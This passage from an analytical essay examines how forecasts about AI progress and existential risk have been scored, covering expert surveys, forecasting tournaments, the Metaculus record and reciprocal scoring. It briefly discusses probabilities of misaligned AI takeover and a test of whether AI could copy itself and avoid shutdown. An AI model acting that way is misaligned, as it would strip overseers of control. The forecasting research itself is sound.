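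None of these graders used rules that the respondents had accepted beforehand, and the graders sometimes disagreed. Levermore did not count the history essay as achieved in February 2023. He also changed his verdict on two other milestones soon after publishing, which moved the experts' score from 0.19 to 0.21. Alexander's list dates AI writing simple Python programs to 2021, four years before the 2022 median forecast of 2025. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the 2022 forecast at around 2027 and the achievement at 2023 or 2024. The different forecast dates probably come from different ways of summarising the same answers. All three graders agree that the 2022 respondents expected the Python milestone too late, but they differ on how late.

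### What safety researchers have told one another

In 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), surveyed about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI. They were at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the funder Open Philanthropy and two university centres, or had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, first because humanity did too little technical safety research, and second because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% to the first question and 30% to the second. One person answered about 2% to both, and another answered 98% and 96%.

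Bensinger had publicly repeated his 2017 prediction that at least 80% of safety researchers at five named organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim much like the first question. Among respondents who said they belonged to those organisations and did technical or strategy research, 11 of 19 (58%) did so. Bensinger reported that his prediction had failed. If an insider could misjudge his colleagues by that much, outsiders who infer the community's views from its best-known essays could easily do worse.

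The questions will be almost impossible to score because they have no closing date and nobody can observe how valuable the future could have been. One respondent pointed out that "drastically less" could describe either the destruction of the world or a wonderful future that might have been better still, and gave a number somewhere between the two interpretations.

Anonymity may have made the answers more candid. One reader compared them with about 15 earlier estimates, most of them given publicly by named people, and found that only about three of the earlier estimates were higher. Another commenter admitted giving lower probabilities when talking to people who might be put off by high ones. If that is common, an anonymous survey will produce a more honest record, but no individual will be accountable for their answers.

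The 2026 summit survey is easier to interpret because it specifies a date, 2100, and two outcomes, but its respondents disagreed about what "permanent human disempowerment" meant. One put extinction below 10% but thought disempowerment quite likely and not necessarily bad. A critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of views, given them influential memos to read, and then polled them. The organisers agreed that the guests were a selected group but thought the memos had less influence than the critic supposed, since many guests had probably formed their views earlier.

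This selection helps explain how "experts" can put the danger at both 5% and 25%. The 5% is the median answer from thousands of AI researchers in 2023, and the 25% is the median answer from 59 people who mostly work on preventing catastrophe. Both figures may accurately record the views of the groups surveyed.

Surveys of the policy community are rarer. In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners and policymakers. IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most expected AGI-like systems within "a few very short years". IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% thought the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI was at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in the technology.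 Legislators can learn something important from this about how worried these people are, but one respondent's threshold might be 1% and another's 30%, so no outcome could show that the 61% were wrong.

### Samotsvety's 25% and Metaculus's 2%

Samotsvety is a small group of forecasters with strong records in public competitions. Eli Lifland, later of the AI Futures Project, co-founded it. In 2022 its members estimated a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over before 2100. A reader pointed out that Metaculus's figure was 2% to 2.5% and asked how two groups of forecasters could differ by a factor of ten.

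Samotsvety and Metaculus forecasters answered different questions. Samotsvety estimated the chance that AI would take power from people, assuming that no other catastrophe came first. The Metaculus figure came from questions about global catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of the world's population within five years. Forecasters there estimated the chance of such a catastrophe and then the chance that AI would be the cause. An AI takeover that killed few people would count for Samotsvety but not for Metaculus.

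The alignment researcher Ryan Greenblatt has guessed that a takeover would lead to human extinction about a quarter of the time. If he is right, a 25% chance of takeover implies about a 6% chance of extinction and a somewhat higher chance of losing a tenth of humanity. The difference in wording therefore probably explains only part of the gap.

The choice of forecasters probably explains some of the rest. Samotsvety's figure came from 11 people whose estimates ranged from 3% to 91.5%. Lifland dropped the highest and lowest and averaged the log odds of the others. He also calculated a figure of 14% for the five who had not been heavily involved in effective altruism before they joined. Lifland gave little weight to Metaculus on this subject because its users gain by making quick forecasts on many questions, and because he guessed that fewer than a fifth of those forecasting AI had studied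 the risk in any depth. Metaculus users also have little to lose by being too optimistic, because their scores would not matter if the world ended.

Wording might matter even more for small probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether the question gave examples of unlikely events and their odds. AI researchers are more used to numbers. Their median answers to four differently worded questions about extinction-level outcomes were all 5% or 10%, but none of those questions gave examples of very small odds.

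### Who answers for a survey

Surveys provide a better record of researchers' beliefs than a collection of quotations, because the organisers decide whom to ask before they know the answers. AI Impacts publishes its respondents' anonymised answers in full, so critics can recalculate the medians or combine the answers in another way. Readers can also use the distribution of answers to check claims that AI researchers never worried about extinction, or that they all expected it.

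It is less clear who is answerable for that record. Critics of the AI Impacts surveys have mostly questioned the organisers about sampling, funding and response rates, and the organisers have replied at length. Nobody has been able to ask the respondents why they thought poker was five years away when AI had already mastered it, because their names are not public. They also faced no consequences for the error. Respondents change between surveys (only 45 of about 740 in 2022 had taken part in 2016), so when the median moves, readers can't easily tell whether individuals changed their minds.

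A panel avoids most of these faults if it keeps the same members, asks questions that specify a date and a test, and scores the answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert on one such panel in spring 2026 expected that by 2030 AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, with 80% success on METR's measure. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028.

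## What happened when AI forecasts were scored

In the summer and autumn of 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, 169 people forecast how well AI would do on several tests over the next few years. They were taking part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran mainly to compare beliefs about threats to humanity's survival. Some of the tournament's 172 questions will stay open until 2100, but 38 had answers by mid-2025, and the institute published the scores that September.

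### Experts against superforecasters

Summaries of the tournament differ on how many superforecasters and experts took part. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Williams, who wrote up the biological risk questions with the institute, gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Williams's figures are almost certainly right, because 89 superforecasters completed the opening survey.

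The superforecasters had earned that label mainly on short-run questions about world politics. The institute found the experts by advertising and by contacting university departments, laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk. They were not a representative sample of their fields, and eight of the 14 experts on biological risk were graduate students.

Participants first forecast alone and wrote down their reasons. They then debated in teams and jointly wrote up the best arguments for the team's median forecast and for higher and lower ones. The organisers rewarded persuasive argument as well as accuracy. Even so, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely moved either side's views. Argument had not settled which side understood AI better, so the outcomes were the first independent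 evidence of this.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had put on the AI results that actually occurred:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems for school students) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
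| Score on QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress. Treating each result as a yes-or-no question gives the experts an average Brier score of 0.58 and the superforecasters 0.82, both worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

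The experts' forecasts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters' forecasts did. If the four results were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But better language models raised all four scores, so the results together may be little stronger as evidence than a single result, which would favour the experts by about 3 to 1.

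The experts may also have been lucky that AI advanced quickly. In climate technology, specialists again expected more progress than superforecasters did, but progress fell short of both groups' forecasts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Specialists may simply expect their own technology to advance quickly, whether or not it does.

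Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose accuracy was at about the 3rd percentile of tournament participants.

Individual forecasters did not beat two mechanical rules, one that always predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Tetlock's experts had lost to a similar rule two decades earlier. The institute points out that many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which suited such rules.

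Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between the middle of the group and its top sixth. The median may have been slightly better than predicting no change, but it didn't beat extending the trend. This gives a community a reason to keep a collective forecast, because the median was much more accurate than a typical member's forecast, but also a reason to doubt the need for one, because anyone could have matched it by extending the trend.

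Superforecasters also underestimated AI progress in forecasts that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt tracked from 2021 to 2023, which covered AI's scores on tests including MATH. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margin, while Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. The forecasts had to be scored more than once to show which group had learned from its mistake.

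The tournament's experts put the chance at 8.6%, close to the 8% Christiano gave in his Olympiad bet with Yudkowsky, though the two questions were worded differently. Christiano's doubt was therefore not unusual, and the superforecasters were more doubtful still. Critics who accuse AI specialists of exaggerating progress have to explain why the specialists underestimated it on these four tests.

The next large batch of questions closes in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. The rule makes clear that Bostrom decides, but the answer will depend on how he uses a contested term.

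### Metaculus and the choice of comparison

A score means little without something to compare it with, as a dispute over Metaculus's AI record shows. A critic calculated a Brier score of 0.237 for the crowd's forecasts and called this "near chance", since saying 50% every time scores 0.25. Metaculus replied that the critic had used only some of the questions. On all 64 yes-or-no questions in its record, the crowd's forecasts scored 0.207, or 0.182 when weighted by forecasters' past accuracy.

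However, always saying 50% is an easy baseline to beat. If 30% of such questions usually turn out "yes", someone who knew only that and said 30% every time would score 0.21, about the same as the crowd. The trend rule that the tournament's participants failed to beat is a harder baseline.

Metaculus did better on 88 questions that asked for a quantity or a date. It scores these by finding the Brier score, at each possible threshold, for the forecast's implied probability that the answer lies below that threshold, then averaging the results. If the possible answers run from 0 to 100, someone who is certain of 40 when the answer is 50 is wrong about a tenth of the thresholds and scores 0.1. The crowd scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a forecast that spread the probability evenly over the whole range. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

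The weighted version was slightly worse than the plain crowd here, at 0.103. It also did worse under the logarithmic score, which penalizes overconfidence severely. The crowd had been overconfident on its worst questions, and the weighted version pushes forecasts further towards the extremes.

This record covers laws, funding and company strategy as well as what AI can do, and Metaculus acknowledges that doing well on the whole set does not guarantee accuracy on any particular question. The record is enough to refute the claim that the crowd was guessing, but not to show that the crowd foresaw how fast AI would advance.

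### Forecasts from people close to AI safety

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, ran a survey around the start of 2025 in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. Most had found the survey through the site's newsletter or its posts on X. Neither Metaculus's users nor the tournament's participants were a sample of the alignment community, but these respondents came closer to being one.

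Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, describes the respondents as fairly typical of people in AI safety. Half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. The respondents were also quite junior, as about three-quarters claimed some experience in AI and most of those had five years or less.

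| Test | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the code the AI starts with and 1 matches human experts. Respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, as the AI Futures Project had, and underestimated them on Cybench and OSWorld.

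Some of this precision is accidental. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks newer models might have scored higher. Respondents also didn't all begin with the same information, because the organisers updated the starting scores several weeks after the survey opened, when a new OpenAI model had already raised FrontierMath from 2% to 24%. And the median can be good even when some answers are careless. A few people forecast RE-Bench scores above the estimated maximum of 1.82.

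Respondents were less accurate about AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

Epoch AI used short explanations from 33 respondents to check two possible reasons why the revenue forecast was too low, and found evidence against both. First, respondents might have confused annualised revenue, which projects the latest rate over a full year, with the total earned in 2025. Nine of the 33 clearly meant annualised revenue, and only two meant the total. Second, the survey had supplied an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold, so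 even tripling the correct figure gives a forecast that is far too low, at $19.2 billion.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for helping people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. These median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time, although three questions are too few to judge anyone by.

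The weapons forecast failed even though many respondents seem to have been right when they argued that AI would struggle to help experts invent new kinds of threat. OpenAI's rules also allowed a model to reach the higher rating by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training, and the models reached it that way. Forecasts on a fourth question, about AI's ability to persuade people, could not be scored because OpenAI abolished the category in April 2025. When a community relies on a company's ratings to settle its questions, the company has some control over the score.

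Critics accuse AI safety researchers of exaggerating how fast AI is improving. This group expected faster progress than almost anyone, but it did not overestimate progress in 2025, at least on these tests. It badly underestimated AI's commercial success and overestimated how much the public would care. The forecasts separated these errors more clearly than essays about AI risk could have. However, the results cover only one year and a self-selected group, and people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

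### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute chose members more deliberately for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which it started in June 2025. Murphy and colleagues selected 339 experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, including highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists at non-profits. Sixty superforecasters and a sample of the public answer the same questions. In the first three rounds, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and together wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers.

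Different kinds of experts gave similar forecasts, so a politician could not get a much more comfortable answer by asking economists instead of computer scientists. Choosing among individuals would make a large difference, because about half of the total variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between people. The rest came from each person's own uncertainty.

The panel surveys the same people repeatedly, so researchers can see whether they have changed their minds. In spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters again answered a first-round question about how important AI would be by 2040. The question used a ten-point scale on which 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Three-quarters of participants changed their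 answers by no more than one point.

The panel is too new to have many scored forecasts, but one short-run forecast can already be compared with a result. In the round that opened on 20 April 2026, panellists forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success on METR's measure by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, before the round had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. Less than three weeks after the round opened, AI had made more than four-fifths of the gain that the median expert forecast for the end of the year. The experts' median will prove too low if any later model in 2026 beats Mythos's result by more than 18 minutes.

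Another test comes in 2027. The median expert expected driverless cars to provide 7.3% of American ride-hailing trips that year, up from an estimated 0.27% in late 2024. Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also works on the panel, expected 2.2%, partly because companies face new regulations in each city. If his forecast turns out to be wrong, readers can check his assumption about regulation.

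### The Millennium Prize question

In 2025 the panel estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven mathematics problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for solving each. Only one, the Poincaré conjecture, had been solved by 2025. For 2030, the median expert said 20.4% and the median superforecaster 20.5%. For 2040, the median expert said 60%, but a quarter of the experts gave less than 30% and another quarter more than 81%.

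AI solved two of the problems in 2026. On 8 September OpenAI released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents worked on it and that the proof passed a check in Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematics. A week earlier, OpenAI had set its model to work on all six open problems. "We didn't expect it to solve any," OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. That proof has also passed a Lean check.

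Even so, the panel's question for 2027 will probably resolve "no". The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute says so. The Clay Institute will consider a solution only after the proof has appeared in a qualifying outlet, at least two years have passed since then, and mathematicians around the world generally accept it. If the two years had begun the day OpenAI released its proof, they would end in September 2028.

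The Clay Mathematics Institute could shorten the wait, because its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018) gives it sole authority to change or interpret the rules, but it doesn't seem inclined to. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) calls the Riemann proof a moment of enormous historic significance but defends the "unhurried nature" of the institute's evaluations. It explains that the rules concern broad acceptance that comes from understanding, as well as correctness.

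Mayland had noticed the two-year rule and gave 2027 only a 2% chance. If the question resolves "no", that forecast will earn a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0004, even though AI had solved two of the problems by 2027. The score would be deserved, because Mayland was forecasting the question as written.

The 2030 question is harder to predict. A qualifying outlet would have to publish one of the proofs by the end of 2028, and mathematicians would have to accept it within about two years. The Poincaré conjecture took seven years from publication to the institute's announcement, and the same delay now would push an announcement to 2033. Computer checking should remove most doubts about correctness, but mathematicians may take longer to understand the proof. Häggström (2026) reports in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that the AI's explanation of the Riemann proof runs to more than 250,000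 pages. OpenAI has said it will not claim the prize, so it has less reason to hurry its proof through a journal.

If the answer is "yes", the experts' 20.4% will score (0.204 − 1)², or about 0.63, and the superforecasters will score the same. Mayland's 40% will score 0.36. If the answer is "no", the panel's medians will score 0.04 and Mayland's forecast 0.16. The proofs already exist, so whether the medians score very well or very badly now depends mostly on journals and a committee.

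The same number can also come from different beliefs about AI. One expert might have reached about 20% by giving a 25% chance to a proof by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance that the Clay Institute would then approve it by 2030. Another might have given 80% to the proof and 25% to approval by 2030. The events of 2026 should have surprised the first expert much more than the second, but their forecasts will get identical scores. Readers could distinguish the two experts by their written explanations, but separate questions about a computer-checked proof and the prize would have worked better.

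Mayland's explanation of the 40% forecast shows the value of such a record. The largest influence was a remark in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium Prize Problem. Mayland had to decide whether this was hype. Hassabis was nearly right about the date, though a rival company solved one first. Mayland was surprised that the other panellists had not given the remark more weight, but thought the Clay Institute's rules might explain their lower forecasts.

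A Metaculus question on when someone would resolve the Riemann hypothesis shows more clearly what forecasters expected from mathematics itself. Days before Alpöge's announcement, its central estimate was 2035, and in July it had been in the 2040s. Häggström reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 a month earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, cautions that many users do not update their forecasts, so an estimate based only on recent ones would have been somewhat earlier, though still far from 2026.

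A median of 2035 does not rule out 2026, so a fair score would need the whole distribution. As a rough guide, if forecasters gave a proof the same chance each year until one was found, a median nine years away would imply about a 7% chance in the next twelve months. The crowd was therefore moving much too slowly after the summer's results, though in the right direction.

Some people responded to the proof by suggesting that the Riemann hypothesis must have been easier than everyone thought. Even if that is true, it does not excuse the forecasts, because judging how hard the problem would be for AI was a large part of the task. Traders on a real-money market, by contrast, raised the price of a resolution of P versus NP, another of the seven problems, before 2028 from 5% to more than 50% within about a week. Mowshowitz thought that 5% had been too low but that the jump was an overreaction.

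## Whether short-term accuracy bears on long-term risk

Forecasters can learn within a few years whether they were right about a benchmark or a company's revenue. The alignment community's central claim, that AI could kill everyone or permanently take power from people, is much harder to check. Narayanan and Kapoor think probabilities for such an event have no basis. Anyone who disagrees with them still has to explain how to hold a forecaster accountable for such a probability.

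### A score nobody can collect

If AI causes human extinction, nobody will be alive to score the forecasts. This also removes the incentive to forecast honestly. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of extinction is q and states a probability of p. The expected penalty under the Brier score is normally q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p = q. But here the first term drops out, because it applies only if extinction happens. The remaining term, (1 − q)p², is lowest when p = 0. Forecasters who care only about their scores should therefore say that extinction is impossible, whatever they believe.

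If humanity survives to 2100, that will be only weak evidence about which forecasters judged the risk from AI better. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The corresponding probabilities that AI would not cause extinction are 97% and 99.62%. The ratio between them is 1.03, so someone who trusted the two groups equally beforehand should still trust them almost equally if humanity survives.

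Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the medians for three dates. A catastrophe here means AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Extinction includes the population falling below 5,000.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
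| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

Survivors could score the forecasts of a catastrophe. If one happened by 2050, it would favour the experts over the superforecasters by about 7 to 1, but this evidence would come only after hundreds of millions of deaths, too late to be much use as a warning. If none happened, the evidence would favour the superforecasters by only 1.04 to 1.

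The groups also disagree about timing. More than a third of the extinction risk falls before 2050 in the experts' median forecasts, compared with less than a tenth in the superforecasters'.

### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds during the tournament, even among the most active participants and despite being paid for persuading others.

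In the journal version of the results, Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence for what they already think, and do so more freely when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. That pattern fits their explanation, but it also fits a sincere belief that AI will be dangerous only once it is far more capable than people, which should lead to ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

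Some participants blamed the format. One recalled that the team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and that teammates often took more than a week to reply, by which time the details of the question were forgotten. Another had wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements in depth. A commenter noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusual.

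### The missing correlation

If argument can't settle the disagreement about long-term risks, readers could give more weight to the estimates of whoever had been most accurate in the short run. The Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 tournament questions that had answers by mid-2025, then compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

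For now, neither superforecasters nor AI experts can use these scores to support their views on extinction risk. The scores don't show that better forecasters were either more or less worried, although the AI experts did underestimate AI progress by less than the superforecasters.

Accuracy and beliefs about risk could still be related, because a score based on 38 questions contains a lot of luck, which hides any real relationship. Suppose the true correlation between skill and worry is 0.3, and 30% of the variation in scores reflects skill. The correlation in the data would be about 0.16 on average (0.3 multiplied by the square root of 0.3). With 169 people, chance alone often produces correlations of up to 0.15 in either direction, so the institute would have had only about an even chance of detecting the relationship. The participants were also similar in accuracy, which makes any relationship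 harder to detect.

Many of the 38 questions were about subjects other than AI, such as hydrogen, carbon capture and nuclear weapons. Someone can be good at forecasting the price of hydrogen without knowing whether an AI would resist being shut down.

Even perfect forecasts of AI progress might not settle the dispute over extinction risk. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, so most of the disagreement was about what such AI would do rather than when it would arrive.

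The questions that close in 2030 include ones about US spending on computer research and labor force participation in rich countries. The institute can then check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about the long run. It hopes to repeat the check in 2050.

Studies like this are possible if somebody keeps the forecasts. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues did the analysis for *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* in 2022 and 2023, using research that began in 1988 and that they extended in 1997. A policymaker who has to decide this year whether to regulate AI can't wait that long.

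### Scoring people on one another's forecasts

Reciprocal scoring judges forecasts against other people's forecasts instead of the missing outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes recruiting forecasters with strong records, dividing them into two groups that can't communicate, and paying each person for predicting the other group's median. If people expect the other group to work hard and reach a sensible answer, their best strategy is to work hard to find that answer too.

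Rewarding forecasters for agreeing with each other can go wrong even if nobody cheats. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, with a prize if all three give the same number. They could do serious modelling and all say 500 million, do a quick search and all say 100 million, or do nothing and all say zero. Each outcome is stable, because anyone who changed their answer alone would lose the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, they can't expect to win with a lazy answer, which is one reason to recruit people who care about being right.

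Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that friends in different groups could coordinate their answers, and that people might leave out information they think the other group lacks. They expect large groups to reduce the second problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it.

The most serious problem for AI risk is that forecasters may think the other group is biased. Suppose someone cares about the truth with weight α and about matching the others with weight π, and loses the square of each gap. The best number to report is

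(α × own estimate + π × expected answer of the others) / (α + π)

The prize rewards predicting the other group's forecast, which matches a forecaster's own estimate only if they expect the group to agree with them. Karger and colleagues assume in their model that everyone has an independent and unbiased clue about the truth, in which case forecasters should expect agreement. But in the AI debate each side knows that the other disagrees. A researcher who believes the risk is 20%, expects the other group to say 0.4%, and gives equal weight to reporting their belief and winning the prize would report 10.2%, which is neither what they believe nor a good prediction of the other group's forecast.

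Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions that would have answers by the end of the month, on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups and also recruited 17 superforecasters. The table shows each group's median error in standard deviations from the control group's average, so lower is better.

| Group | People | Who won the $100 prizes | Median error |
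|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | People drawn at random | −0.34 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | Those closest to the outcomes | −0.53 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | Those closest to the superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | Those closest to the outcomes | −0.87 |

People who tried to match the superforecasters (reciprocal scoring) were as accurate as people who tried to match reality (Brier scoring), and both groups clearly beat the control group. On a second measure, which used the whole range of values each person thought plausible, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring. That measure is hard to interpret because people could improve their expected score by pretending to be certain of one value.

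The experiment shows that expecting to be compared with good forecasters can make people try harder, but it doesn't show that the method works for questions about 2100. The questions closed within four weeks, and participants could look up recent figures for most of them. The superforecasters whose answers served as the target were themselves competing to match real outcomes, so those outcomes still constrained the whole exercise. There is no such constraint when two groups predict each other's estimates of extinction.

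The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for its questions about years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what the experts and superforecasters would say, so they didn't have to distort their own forecasts to win. Those who predicted these groups' answers best were less worried about AI. Among the top fifth, the median estimate of extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts, though only five experts were included.

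The superforecasters' higher scores for predicting other people's forecasts do not establish that the better judges think the risk is low. Hadshar reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting the experts. The superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and they are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. The participants most worried about AI also overestimated how worried everyone else was, which is an error about other people's views rather than about AI.

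The case for reciprocal scoring is stronger when the question is what a policy would do. Comparing ordinary conditional forecasts can be misleading here. A forecaster may expect more deaths if a government requires masks, even if they are sure that masks save lives, because governments tend to require masks when an epidemic is severe. Similarly, researchers might give a higher chance of an AI catastrophe if Congress passes a strict safety law, since a frightening accident would make such a law more likely. Karger and colleagues avoided this problem by asking two teams of a dozen strong forecasters to assume that a policy began immediately and everything else stayed the same. The teams used reciprocal scoring to rank 13 American policies against COVID-19 by their effect on deaths, an effect nobody could observe directly.

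### Finding an earlier test

Another approach is to look for events in the next few years that would change people's minds about the long run. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. This study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, covered both extinction and a collapse of civilisation that lasted at least a million years.

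The two sides spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking, including on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. By the end they could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain why their forecasts changed so little. The worried group's median probability of a catastrophe of this kind by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because of the attention that politicians and the public had started paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

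The participants then looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would bring the sides closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could, for example, copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

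There is a reason to expect such a small result from so much effort. Forecasters can't consistently expect to change their minds in one particular direction, since they would then have reason to change them already. The institute gives the example of a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and the chance of seeing a warning sign at 20%. The sceptic would raise the risk estimate to 3.37% if the sign appeared and lower it to 0.41% if it didn't. The average of these two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is still 1%. Only a rare and dramatic event could raise the sceptic's estimate to anywhere near 20%.

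The study did show that much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought AI was about 90% likely to outperform people in almost all economically important thinking work by 2100. The worried group's median probability for a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction and widespread misery, was 40%, and the sceptics' was 30%. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450.

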